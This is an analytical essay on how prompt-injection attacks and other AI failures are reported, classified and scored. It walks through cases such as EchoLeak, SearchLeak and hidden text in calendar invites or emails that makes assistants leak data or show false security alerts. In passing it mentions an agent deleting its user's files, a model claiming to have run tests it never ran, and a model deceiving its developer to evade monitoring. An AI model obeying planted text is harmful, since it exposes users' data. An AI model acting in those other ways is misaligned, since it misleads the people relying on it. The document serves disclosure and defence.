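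Google also judges a report of prompt injection by its effect on a victim. Under criteria Google published in 2023, an injection is in scope if the victim can't see it and it changes their account or assets. It is also in scope if it affects a tool whose response decides something that directly affects other users. Making a product generate prohibited or false content "in your own session" is out of scope. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's later AI programme excludes prompt injections as such, but accepts attacks that modify a victim's data or leak it without approval.

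According to TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection security flaws or AI limitations*, Microsoft rejected several reports about its Copilot assistant for the same reason: the impact stayed within the user's own session and nobody gained unauthorised access to data.

To decide whether a prompt injection is a reportable vulnerability, it is better to ask who it harms than whether it was direct or indirect. Both questions usually lead to the same conclusion, but if a customer types a jailbreak into a shop's assistant and reads other people's orders, the shop has a vulnerability even though the injection was direct.

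SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the reverse problem. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* explains that an attacker could build a link that put instructions into Copilot's search. The attacker's text arrived through a field meant for the user's own query. Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how one click could expose login codes, emails, meeting details and private files. The flaw received an identifier, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers before the finders published.

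A harder case is when a scammer persuades a user to paste a prompt into their own assistant. If the user can read the whole prompt, this is much like pasting code into a browser, and the supplier has a fair reason to reject the report. If part of the prompt is invisible on the screen, the user can't have agreed to that part. This looks more like the Windows shortcut flaw, in which the display hid part of a command.

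### Can a supplier say that its model was only tricked?

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two leads developers to the wrong defences. A model doesn't separate commands from data, so training it to prefer some instructions, or marking some text as data, makes an attack less likely to succeed but not impossible.

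David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for an attacker who lacks them. In the standard example, a compiler has permission to write to a computer's billing file, and a user destroys that file by naming it as the compiler's output file. Engineers regard this as a vulnerability even though the compiler was only tricked, and they know how to repair it, but David C argues that nobody can remove the confusion from a model.

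David C argues that because designers know in advance that a model is inherently confusable, they should limit the damage with ordinary code and assume that an attacker may get to use any tool the model can call. The fact that people are inherently confusable too is therefore little excuse for a supplier. One rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading text from some party should keep only that party's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a model.

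The NCSC argument seems right, and it undermines the excuse. A supplier can reasonably answer that a user was tricked, because it didn't build the user or decide what the user may do, but it did both for the assistant. Many ordinary software exploits also work by making a program process input as something it isn't, and nobody accepts that as an excuse. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how trouble becomes predictable when a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Someone at the supplier or deployer chose that combination.

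The excuse is still partly valid when the model is misinformed but not taken over. Suppose someone sends an email falsely claiming that a meeting has moved to Thursday, and the assistant tells the user that, according to the email, the meeting has moved. A careful human secretary would have done the same. The product has failed only if the email changes what the assistant does, or if the assistant presents the sender's claim as its own.

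MITRE's list of weaknesses also puts the fault in the product. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* gives the definition, in which the way a product constructs its prompts "causes the LLM to fail to distinguish" a user's input from the developer's directions. This wording is a little too hopeful because it suggests that better prompts would fix the problem, when they would only make it rarer if David C is right.

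### Which injections received identifiers

EchoLeak is the best-known case. Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how a single email from someone with no account could make Copilot send out a company's data. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and the filter that removed links. Under rule 4.1.6 of the CVE Program, evading the classifier would not normally have counted as a vulnerability by itself, but the loss of data clearly did.

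According to the record in GCVE (2025), Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 and rated it critical, at 9.3. The record marks the attack as needing no user interaction and the product as available only as a hosted service. By contrast, OpenAI generally doesn't assign identifiers to faults of that kind.

CVE-2024-3303 let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private GitLab issue, an entry in a project's task tracker. GitLab (2025) describes the attack as complex and says it required an account and some action by the victim. GitLab still accepted the report through its bug bounty, credited the finder and fixed the flaw in three release lines.

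The coding tool Windsurf could follow instructions placed in a file's name. The security company Tenable, not Windsurf, assigned the identifier, CVE-2025-36730. CIRCL lists the attack as requiring the victim's active participation and all its impacts as low. The summary describes the tool following the instructions but mentions no theft or damage. Tenable came close to treating the injection as a vulnerability in itself, which Microsoft declined to do in 2023.

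In September 2025 Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail reported to Google that text in invisible characters could alter what its Gemini assistant told users. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* (vict0ni) describes a calendar invitation whose visible title was "Meeting". Gemini told the invited user, "Meeting. It is optional." FireTail could also replace the organiser's identity, the description and the meeting link, even if the victim hadn't accepted the invitation. *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (Android Authority, 2025) describes another demonstration, in which Gemini recommended a malicious site as a place to buy a cheap phone.

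Google declined to treat this as a security bug. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's explanation that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that acting on it "would not make our users less prone to such attacks".

In February 2025, other researchers had reported attacks on Gemini that also began with a calendar invitation, and Google responded differently. Expert Insights' *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites* reports that Google added several layers of defence and paid the researchers a bounty.

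| Case | What the attacker could do | What the victim had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Take a company's internal data | Nothing | Identifier and fix |
| SearchLeak | Take emails, login codes and files | Click a link | Identifier and fix |
| GitLab | Take the contents of a private issue | Some action | Identifier and fix |
| Windsurf | Make the tool follow planted instructions | Take an active part | Identifier from another company |
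| Gemini, February 2025 | Cause privacy, financial and operational harm | Use the assistant normally | Defences and a bounty |
| Gemini, September 2025 | Change what the assistant tells the user | Use the assistant normally | Refused as social engineering |

The most likely reason for the refusal is the attack's effect. In most of the accepted cases the product itself gave away data or took an action, whereas in the refused case the harm depended on a person believing what the product told them. User interaction doesn't explain the refusal, since several of the accepted attacks needed at least one click. Nor does the lack of a complete cure, because nobody has one for prompt injection. One refusal is weak evidence for a general rule, but the February reports went to the same company about the same assistant, which supports this explanation.

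Google's second reason, that a fix wouldn't help users, is weak. BGR reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the same technique, so suppliers can evidently defend against it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* also describes how Gemini replaces an unsafe address in an email summary with "suspicious link removed". Google would have little reason to do this if product changes couldn't protect people from deception.

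### An email makes the assistant send data to a stranger

The first of the five cases is a vulnerability. An outsider wrote the text, and the assistant disclosed the user's confidential data. The social-engineering exclusion doesn't apply, because the attacker didn't have to fool a person.

The identifier should normally be assigned to the assistant, meaning the application that connected the mailbox, the model and the means of sending data out. The finder should report the flaw to that application's supplier. If the same hidden text works in several applications that use the same model, the model's supplier should also be told and should record a flaw, since more training may reduce the attack's success rate everywhere the model is used.

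If the assistant asked for approval before sending anything, and the user agreed after seeing the recipient and the contents in the approval box, the attack is much closer to ordinary phishing. If the box showed only "Send the summary?" without the stranger's address, the product misled the user about what they were approving. Microsoft's example of a box that names the wrong file is very similar.

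A finder may show only that the hidden text changes the assistant's answer, for instance by making it reply in rhyme. That is a flaw but not yet a vulnerability, because nobody has lost anything and the attacker has gained nothing. The supplier should still keep the report, because if a later release lets the assistant send email, the same weakness could expose the user's data without any change to the model.

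### The assistant shows the user a false link

In the fifth case, the assistant deceives the person by showing them a link that steals their password. The security company Permiso demonstrated a very similar attack in *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* in January 2026. Hidden text in an email made Copilot add a false security alert, with a link, to its summary of that email. Results varied across the three places where users could request a summary. Outlook's "Summarize" button sometimes detected the text and refused, while Copilot in Teams was the most likely to comply.

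Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* describes a similar problem in Google's assistant, which was reported to 0din, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws. In one example, Gemini's summary of an email warned the recipient that their password was compromised and gave them a number to call, as though the warning came from Google.

The usual argument for blaming the user, that they should have checked, is weaker when they read a summary of an email, because the summary removes most of what they would check. People learn to look at the sender's address, distrust urgent requests and see where a link leads, but a summary replaces the sender's name and layout with the supplier's own. The user could open the original email, but the summary is meant to save them that trouble, and the hidden text wouldn't be visible there. Someone who follows the ordinary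 advice is therefore in much the same position as someone looking at a false address bar.

Permiso calls this "trust transfer". *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) quotes an email from Andi Ahmeti, who found the flaw, saying the most interesting result was "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant's interface. This is plausible, but it is Ahmeti's impression, as Permiso tested Copilot and didn't measure how many users would believe the alert. The effect might be stronger in a conversation, because planted instructions could make the assistant answer a hesitant user's objections.

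Google's own rules include a better argument against blaming the user. SecurityWeek reports that Google accepts reports of attacks that enable phishing through web code planted on its branded sites, if the code persists, other users see it and the attack is convincing. The attack doesn't qualify if the page carries a "user-generated content" warning. This rule makes sense only if Google's name makes a lie more credible and a label can remove that credibility. A Gemini summary also appears under Google's name, and a stranger's words inside it may carry no label. The rule doesn't cover summaries, because the attacker plants an instruction and Gemini writes the text. But the same reasoning applies, and it is hard to reconcile with Google's answer to FireTail.

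Microsoft treated the Permiso report as a vulnerability. It reproduced the behaviour within five days, finished the fix on 11 March and published CVE-2026-26133 the next day. In some tests, though, Copilot had also put recent internal messages into the attacker's link, so a click could send them to the attacker. The GCVE (2026) record describes the flaw as an information disclosure that requires user interaction, and doesn't mention the false alert. Microsoft might therefore not have assigned an identifier for the deception alone, although its definition of spoofing gives it grounds to do so.

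The fifth case should count as a vulnerability if an attacker can make the assistant present the attacker's link as its own advice or as a message from the supplier. Users can reasonably expect the assistant not to present a stranger's words as the supplier's. That expectation is an implicit security policy, and the attack damages the integrity of what users read. It will usually be less severe than the first case, because the victim has to click the link and then type a password. By the same test, Google should have accepted FireTail's report as a vulnerability, probably one of modest severity.

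If the assistant writes "The sender asks you to reset your password at this address", it has described the email accurately, and the attack is ordinary phishing. The supplier may want to block such links, but if a filter misses one, rule 4.1.6 excuses the miss as imperfect detection.

Suppose instead that a user asks for their bank's login page and the assistant recommends a fake one that it found on the web. Nobody has injected an instruction, although a criminal may have designed the page to be found. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover a technique for changing a Google Maps listing's score with undetected fake reviews, but not a report that one particular business probably has fake ratings. Similarly, a repeatable way to make an assistant recommend fake login pages should go to the security team as a possible vulnerability, while a single wrong link is a flaw that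 the supplier should record and correct.

Suppliers can fix much of this without making people or models harder to deceive. They can show who supplied each link and where it leads, and mark text that came from outside. They can also keep real security alerts out of summaries, so that users can learn to treat any alert there as false.

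## Harmful behaviour without an attacker, and the taxonomies that cover it

Suppose a parent asks a chat model how much of a medicine to give a small child, and the model names a dose that is far too high. Nobody has tampered with the model or with anything it read. This is the fourth of the five cases, in which a model gives dangerous false advice to someone who did nothing to provoke it. A model may also fail without an attacker by ranking job applicants differently based on their names, praising a hopeless business plan because its author is proud of it, or claiming to have run tests that it never ran.

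The CVE definition leaves these out because nobody exploits anything. In security, a loss of integrity means that somebody changed data without authorisation, so the wrong dose doesn't count as one, even though it leaves the parent with false information. A security team is right to answer "not a vulnerability", but the supplier should not close the report there, because a wrong dose can hurt someone far more than a leaked calendar can.

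### Flaw, hazard, incident and vulnerability

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed the word "flaw" for such failures. They define it as "unexpected model behavior" that falls outside the model's stated intent and scope. Intent is what the supplier says the model is for and how well it should perform. Scope is the limits of its intended operation, including known weaknesses. The supplier would publish both in an extended version of the model card, the document that describes a model to its users. If the card for a malware detector stated a false alarm rate of 0.1%, for example, a finder could demonstrate a flaw by showing that the real rate was higher.

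Longpre and colleagues use a different definition, which goes back partly to a 2025 paper that Longpre also led. They define four terms:

- A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that "allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system.
- A hazard is "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". Safety engineers commonly use this word.
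- An incident is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.
- A vulnerability has the same definition as a hazard, word for word, except that security professionals use it for threats to software.

The last definition is too loose to use for deciding what counts, and the narrower one in the CVE rules is more useful. The definition of a flaw is close to the second half of the CVE definition, except that the policy violated doesn't have to be about security.

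The two definitions of a flaw differ on the wrong dose. Cattell and colleagues see a scope statement mainly as a way to exclude known problems that the supplier can't or won't resolve within a year. A supplier could therefore write "may give false medical information" on the card, and the wrong dose would no longer be a flaw. Under Longpre and colleagues' definition, it could still be a flaw despite the warning, because users can reasonably expect a model not to recommend a dangerous dose, and that expectation is an implicit policy. The word "unexpected" also fits flattery poorly, because flattery may be exactly what the training rewarded.

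Cattell and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which would bring a use of a general-purpose model into scope once enough people adopt it, even if the supplier never intended it. Medical questions would surely qualify. But someone must still set the threshold and review the uses, and until then the scope depends on the supplier's card. Longpre and colleagues' definition seems better for deciding which reports to accept. A detailed card is more useful afterwards, when the supplier and the finder disagree about whether the model did anything wrong.

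Read literally, the definition of an incident includes any policy violation, so a researcher who gets one prohibited answer during a test has caused an incident. Asking whether harm has occurred is more useful, and Longpre and colleagues' own reporting form includes that question.

### Should a supplier accept reports of every flaw?

Suppliers can't find every serious flaw themselves, particularly when people use a model in ways nobody considered during development. Without a channel for reporting flaws, the complaints that become public come mostly from people with money or an audience. Cattell and colleagues give the example of the New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and presented evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. In another of their examples, investigative journalists uncovered racial bias in COMPAS, a program already in use to predict whether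 defendants would reoffend.

Finders also can't always tell which kind of problem they have found. Suppose a coding model keeps recommending a software package that doesn't exist. The answer is false but involves no attacker until a criminal registers the name and publishes malware under it. A supplier that had rejected the first report would have ignored an early warning of the attack.

The obvious objection is that there would be too many reports. Everybody expects a model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues point out that a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use to its maker, and that even thousands of such reports may change little. A report of a repeatable way round the filter is much more useful. Some other failures are ones a developer considers unacceptable even once. Someone has to judge where each failure falls between these extremes, and a supplier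 with hundreds of millions of users can't do that by hand for every bad answer.

Security researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues had a related worry, that reports with slightly different prompts could flood a reporting system. They suggested software that groups reports by meaning. This would help a good deal, and duplicate reports of unprovoked errors are worth counting. If three hundred people independently report the same wrong dose, the error is not a fluke, but the count doesn't show how common it is, because people report only the errors they notice.

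A harder objection is that a finder and a supplier can agree on what a model did and disagree about whether it was wrong. Cattell and colleagues consider a moderation system that is meant to treat political groups equally. If one group breaks the harassment rules more often than another, the system can apply the rules consistently or remove the groups' posts at equal rates, but not both. Either side can also distort the evidence. A finder can collect damning examples that reveal no general bias, and a supplier can dismiss a sound report by citing statistics that outsiders can't check.

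Bias is nearly impossible to show with a screenshot. Suppose a model recommends interviews for 53% of applicants from one group and 50% of equally qualified applicants from another. A tester who sends separate applications for each group needs about 4,350 from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few members of the public will run a test that large, so a supplier that requires such proof before considering a complaint will receive very few reports of bias.

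Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel for these disputes. The supplier first checks that the examples support the report, then decides whether the behaviour falls within the model card's scope and violates its intent. If the supplier rejects the report, the finder can appeal to the panel, which can examine confidential data that the supplier would never show the finder. Organisers tried a version of this at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024, with model cards, statistically valid reports and a panel. Longpre and colleagues think the trial showed that such a process is feasible. However, suppliers that take part in an event have agreed to the panel beforehand, and getting suppliers in general to agree would be the hardest step.

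The remaining objection is that many flaws have no clear fix. Suppliers can reasonably decline to promise a repair date for these flaws, but that is a weak reason to refuse the report, because they would lose the examples they need for later testing. Cattell and colleagues want suppliers to keep the examples from each accepted report and rerun them regularly, since a problem that disappears in one version can return in the next.

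These objections mostly concern what a supplier should admit or repair. They are much weaker as reasons not to accept and record a report, provided the supplier can sort the reports it receives.

### Twelve reporting systems and a form that takes everything

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026. Developers run four of them. The others belong to government-backed coordinators, such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, and to databases such as the AI Incident Database (AIID), which collects cases from the news. Their table also includes FLARE-AI, the form they then built.

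| System | What it accepts | Required fields |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Google's AI bounty | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents | 6–9 |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | All incidents | 15 |
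| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bounty | Vulnerabilities, hazards and previously reported incidents | 9 |
| AIID | Hazards, vulnerabilities and all incidents | 7 |
| AIAAIC, a repository run by independent researchers | Hazards, vulnerabilities and all incidents | 9 |
| OECD framework, not yet a public form | Hazards, vulnerabilities and all incidents | 7 |
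| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities and all incidents | 6 |

None of the developers' four forms accepted hazards. If the parent notices the wrong dose in time, nobody is harmed and nobody has attacked anything, so the report describes a hazard. The five surveyed reporting systems that would accept it belong to organisations that can't change the model. A developer might accept the report informally, but a finder who relied on the published scopes would conclude that the developer didn't want it.

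The systems differ in other ways that affect finders. The longest form has 53 fields and the shortest has seven, including optional fields. Three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, nine have a route to publication and eight share reports with other organisations in some way. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw plausibly affects several models.

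Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers and 14 academics. People who receive reports wanted more detail, while people who write them wanted shorter forms. Academics pointed out that outsiders often can't know whether a failure comes from the training data or the system prompt, so reporters should not have to give a cause. The academics also noted that flattery can look trivial in one conversation but become serious across a population.

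FLARE-AI accepts reports of any flaw and sorts them afterwards. The first question on the form is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, because possessing the evidence can be illegal. If it does, the form stops there and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The next questions are whether harm has already occurred and whether somebody with bad intent could use the flaw. The answers determine whether the reporter fills in a form for a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. There are six required fields and up to 30 in all. The reporter can download the result or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once.

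With these questions, the wrong dose is an incident report if the child was harmed and a hazard report if not. An ordinary jailbreak is a vulnerability report, because somebody with bad intent could obviously use it, although it usually isn't a vulnerability under the CVE rules. This does little damage if everyone uses the label to decide where to send the report, and not to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. The question about bad intent is also hard for a layperson to answer, since a parent who has just been given a wrong dose by the model is unlikely to know whether a criminal could make it repeat the error.

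Accepting every report at this stage adds little work for FLARE-AI, because the developers who receive the reports judge them and can close any that fall outside their scope. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers test early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had already found, and changed the form as a result. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

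### The wrong dose is a reportable flaw

The fourth case is not a vulnerability, but the supplier should accept, record and answer the report even if it has given users a general warning that the model can make mistakes. That warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong, and the supplier needs the report to find out.

How much evidence the supplier should ask for depends on the failure. One conversation is enough when the answer would be unacceptable even once, for example if it recommends a potentially lethal dose. For lesser errors, the finder should repeat the question in fresh sessions or show the same mistake across several similar questions. Showing flattery requires a comparison, such as submitting the same business plan twice, once as the finder's own and once as a rival's, to see whether the verdict changes. A suspicion of bias based on a few examples is also worth recording,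 though the supplier will have to do most of the testing.

The report should go to the people who train and test the model. If the security team receives it first, they should pass it on. The supplier should reply saying whether it reproduced the behaviour and whether it considers the behaviour acceptable. If the dispute is about values, the supplier can reply that the model behaved as intended and record the disagreement. If someone has already come to harm, the supplier should record both an incident and a flaw, because the flaw will remain after the incident is over.

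The classification changes if an attacker learns to cause the behaviour or profit from it. The clearest example is a software package that the model invents. If anyone can register the package's name and the model then sends developers to it, the supplier has a possible vulnerability to investigate.

### What the taxonomies sort on

A supplier that accepts a wide range of reports needs a way to classify them. Several organisations have published taxonomies, and the same report can fall into very different categories depending on which one the supplier uses.

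Microsoft classifies attacks first by how they work and then by their effect. Its three families are manipulating a model's response, tampering with the model during training, and using the model to infer secrets about its data or design. When an attack only influences what the model outputs, Microsoft marks it as a "content-related issue" instead of assigning a severity, and assesses it separately under its principles for responsible AI. The classification has no entry for a wrong answer that nobody provoked, because every entry describes something an attacker does.

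0DIN sorts vulnerabilities by six boundaries that an attacker might cross. They cover prompt extraction, prompt injection, escaping the environment where a model runs code, exhausting its computing resources, manipulating content, and stealing weights. Prompt injection includes overriding safety mechanisms, so it covers jailbreaks. The survey by Longpre and colleagues lists hazards as within 0DIN's scope, but each of the six descriptions involves a researcher or an attacker, and the wrong dose fits none of them.

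OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. The 2025 list mixes attacks, such as prompt injection, with design faults, such as "excessive agency", and bad results, such as misinformation, so one event can match several entries. The misinformation entry covers the wrong dose.

AVID classifies vulnerabilities by their effect, which can concern security, ethics or performance. Whether or not anyone attacked the model, a false answer can be a performance problem and a biased answer can be an ethical problem.

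MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is meant to classify weaknesses by the underlying mistake. Its *CWE VIEW* on AI products, from April 2026, contains 17 of the list's 944 weaknesses. Only four are specific to AI, and the other 13 are familiar software mistakes that are common in products using AI. In it, MITRE acknowledges that it is still difficult to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. It adds that most weaknesses describe insecure behaviour, whether that comes from code, configuration or data. If that is right, a behaviour shouldn't be kept off the list just because a model learned it.

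Two of the four AI weaknesses matter most here. One, MITRE's *CWE-1427*, covers prompt injection caused by how a product builds its prompts. In MITRE's example, a program explains the difference between two weaknesses until someone adds a request for a pirate poem about parrots. Analysts may assign CWE-1427 to real vulnerabilities, but MITRE cautions that jailbreaks and indirect injections could have a different root cause.

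MITRE's *CWE-1426* covers products that don't properly check a model's output against the intended "security, content, or privacy policy". This wording is broad enough to include the wrong dose, because a ban on dangerous medical advice is a content policy. But MITRE discourages analysts from assigning the class to real vulnerabilities, since they often misinterpret it and MITRE may change it substantially. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three CVE records that use it anyway. The most recent, for GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code, involves an attacker. CIRCL lists 29 records under CWE-1427.

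Analysts may also use MITRE's *CWE-1434* when a product runs a model with settings that produce too many wrong answers. It would cover the wrong dose if, for instance, the deployer had set the model to choose its words too randomly, but not if the model had learned something false.

None of these organisations has classified the five cases, so most of the placements in this table are judgements.

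| Case | Microsoft | OWASP (2025) | 0DIN | AVID | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden text makes an assistant send data to a stranger | Prompt injection | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure | Prompt injection | Security | CWE-1427, unless the root cause is misplaced trust in the email |
| 2. A user gets a prohibited answer | Content-related issue | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Security or ethics | No settled class |
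| 3. An agent deletes its user's files | No place without an attacker | Excessive agency | No place without an attacker | Performance, perhaps security | CWE-250, unnecessary privileges |
| 4. Unprovoked dangerous advice | No place in the table | Misinformation | No place | Performance or ethics | CWE-1426 by its wording; CWE-1434 if the settings are at fault |
| 5. An assistant shows a link that steals a password | Content-related issue, unless data also leaks | Prompt injection | Prompt injection or content manipulation | Security | CWE-1427 or CWE-1426 |

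The taxonomies roughly agree only on the first case. In the second, Microsoft treats the jailbreak as a content issue, while 0DIN treats the same jailbreak as a crossed security boundary. Neither of those taxonomies covers the third case if the agent acted by mistake, but it fits OWASP and CWE well because both list giving a program more power than it needs as a fault. A taxonomy that sorts by effects or underlying mistakes can include the fourth case, but a taxonomy of attacks can't, however many entries its publisher adds.

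The taxonomies also disagree about attacks. Microsoft treats system prompt extraction as out of scope, whereas OWASP and 0DIN each list it as a separate entry. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck assigned a CVE identifier to a flaw that let users of a product called OpsTree REMS make its assistant reveal its hidden instructions. Microsoft's classification would have put the same behaviour in a Microsoft product out of scope.

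A separate catalogue for AI might not solve this. Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, argue that the CVE and CWE lists suit static faults in code and miss those that come from a model's behaviour or training data. They propose a new database with 15 fields per entry, which they want to cover biased training data. But their four classes of weakness concern malicious samples, disturbed inputs, learning algorithms that crafted inputs can mislead, and poor protection of private data, so the wrong dose would be hard to place there too.

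The most practical way for a supplier to keep its own records is probably to note separately what happened, who was or could be harmed, whether an attacker was involved, and what mistake caused it, if known. The supplier can then translate the record into whichever taxonomy the recipient uses. FLARE-AI works roughly like this, with separate fields for flaws, harms, attackers' tactics and effects on the system.

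### What suppliers must report by law

Everything so far concerns reports that outsiders send to suppliers. Some laws also require suppliers to report to governments, and under those laws, whether a supplier must report depends mostly on harm.

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

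1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

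A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

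New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that gave the Act its present form, also published by the State Senate, has the same four-part definition but a much shorter deadline. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a broader test, under which a "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

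| Law | Who must report | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| RAISE Act, New York | The same developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | 24 hours, as in California |
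| AI Act, Article 73, EU | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

New York's deadline starts when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief, so a developer can't extend it by putting off a formal decision. The duty to report also covers developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less, but the attorney general can seek penalties only from those above that threshold. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones.

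None of the five cases, as described, would be reportable in California or New York. Even if the parent followed the model's advice and the child died, it is hard to find a part of the definition that would apply. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, and a wrong answer is not a loss of control in any ordinary sense. A universal jailbreak that gets a model to give instructions for a biological weapon isn't reportable either until somebody uses it to cause harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth part of the definition is the main exception to the requirement of harm, and the only part that depends on how the behaviour was provoked.

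The EU test would cover more unprovoked failures. A general chat model usually isn't a high-risk system, so the wrong dose would normally fall outside Article 73. But Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and a death could qualify. Recruitment tools are generally high-risk. If one ranked applicants by ethnic origin in breach of EU equality law, its provider might have to report a serious incident, even without an attacker or physical harm.

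Both state laws exclude the risk from information publicly available in a substantially similar form, but only if it comes from a "source other than a foundation model". Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June partly by showing that other companies' models could do the same things. That argument wouldn't count under this exclusion, so suppliers can't lower the legal standard by pointing to one another's models.

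Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the responsible office in either state. The office must review reports from developers, but it is not required to review those from the public.

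## Scoring how severe a behaviour flaw is

A supplier that accepts reports of every kind of flaw will get more than it can handle at once, so it needs a way to rank them. Software companies mostly start from a CVSS score. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains CVSS and publishes the formula, so anyone can recompute a published score.

### How EchoLeak got 9.3

The number people usually quote is the base score, which describes the flaw itself. (Optional metrics adjust it for known attacks or for conditions at a particular organisation.) In version 3.1 the scorer makes eight choices, and seven of them have a numerical value. These are the published choices for EchoLeak, the flaw that let a single email make Microsoft's Copilot send out a company's data:

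| Metric | Choice for EchoLeak | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network: the attacker can be anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Changed: the damage spreads beyond the faulty component | Decides which formula applies |
| Confidentiality | High loss | 0.56 |
| Integrity | Low loss | 0.22 |
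| Availability | No loss | 0 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Combine the three kinds of damage: 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568.
2. Turn that into an impact score. When the scope has changed, the formula is 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵, which gives 4.717.
3. Calculate how easy the attack is: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.
4. Add the two results, multiply by 1.08 because the scope has changed, cap the total at 10 and round up to one decimal place: 1.08 × 8.604 = 9.293, which becomes 9.3.

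Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical.

FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into low, medium, high and critical by judgement, then adjusted the CVSS formula until its results matched. The constants in the formula, such as 7.52, therefore don't measure anything. A CVSS score shows where a flaw falls in the experts' ranking, so a score of 8 doesn't mean that a flaw is twice as harmful as one that scores 4.

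### A prohibited answer scores 0

In the second of the five cases, a user gets a prohibited answer in their own session. All three kinds of damage are "none", so the first step gives 0, and a flaw with no impact scores 0 in CVSS however easy it is to exploit.

CVSS measures damage to computer systems and their data, so it correctly gives a 0 both to a jailbreak that produces a lock-picking tutorial and to one that produces working instructions for a biological weapon. The scale therefore can't help a supplier rank the two.

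A scorer who finds a score of 0 unacceptable can classify the prohibited answer as a "low" loss of integrity. This raises the score to 4.3 (medium) if the attacker needs an ordinary account, even though nobody has changed any data without permission.

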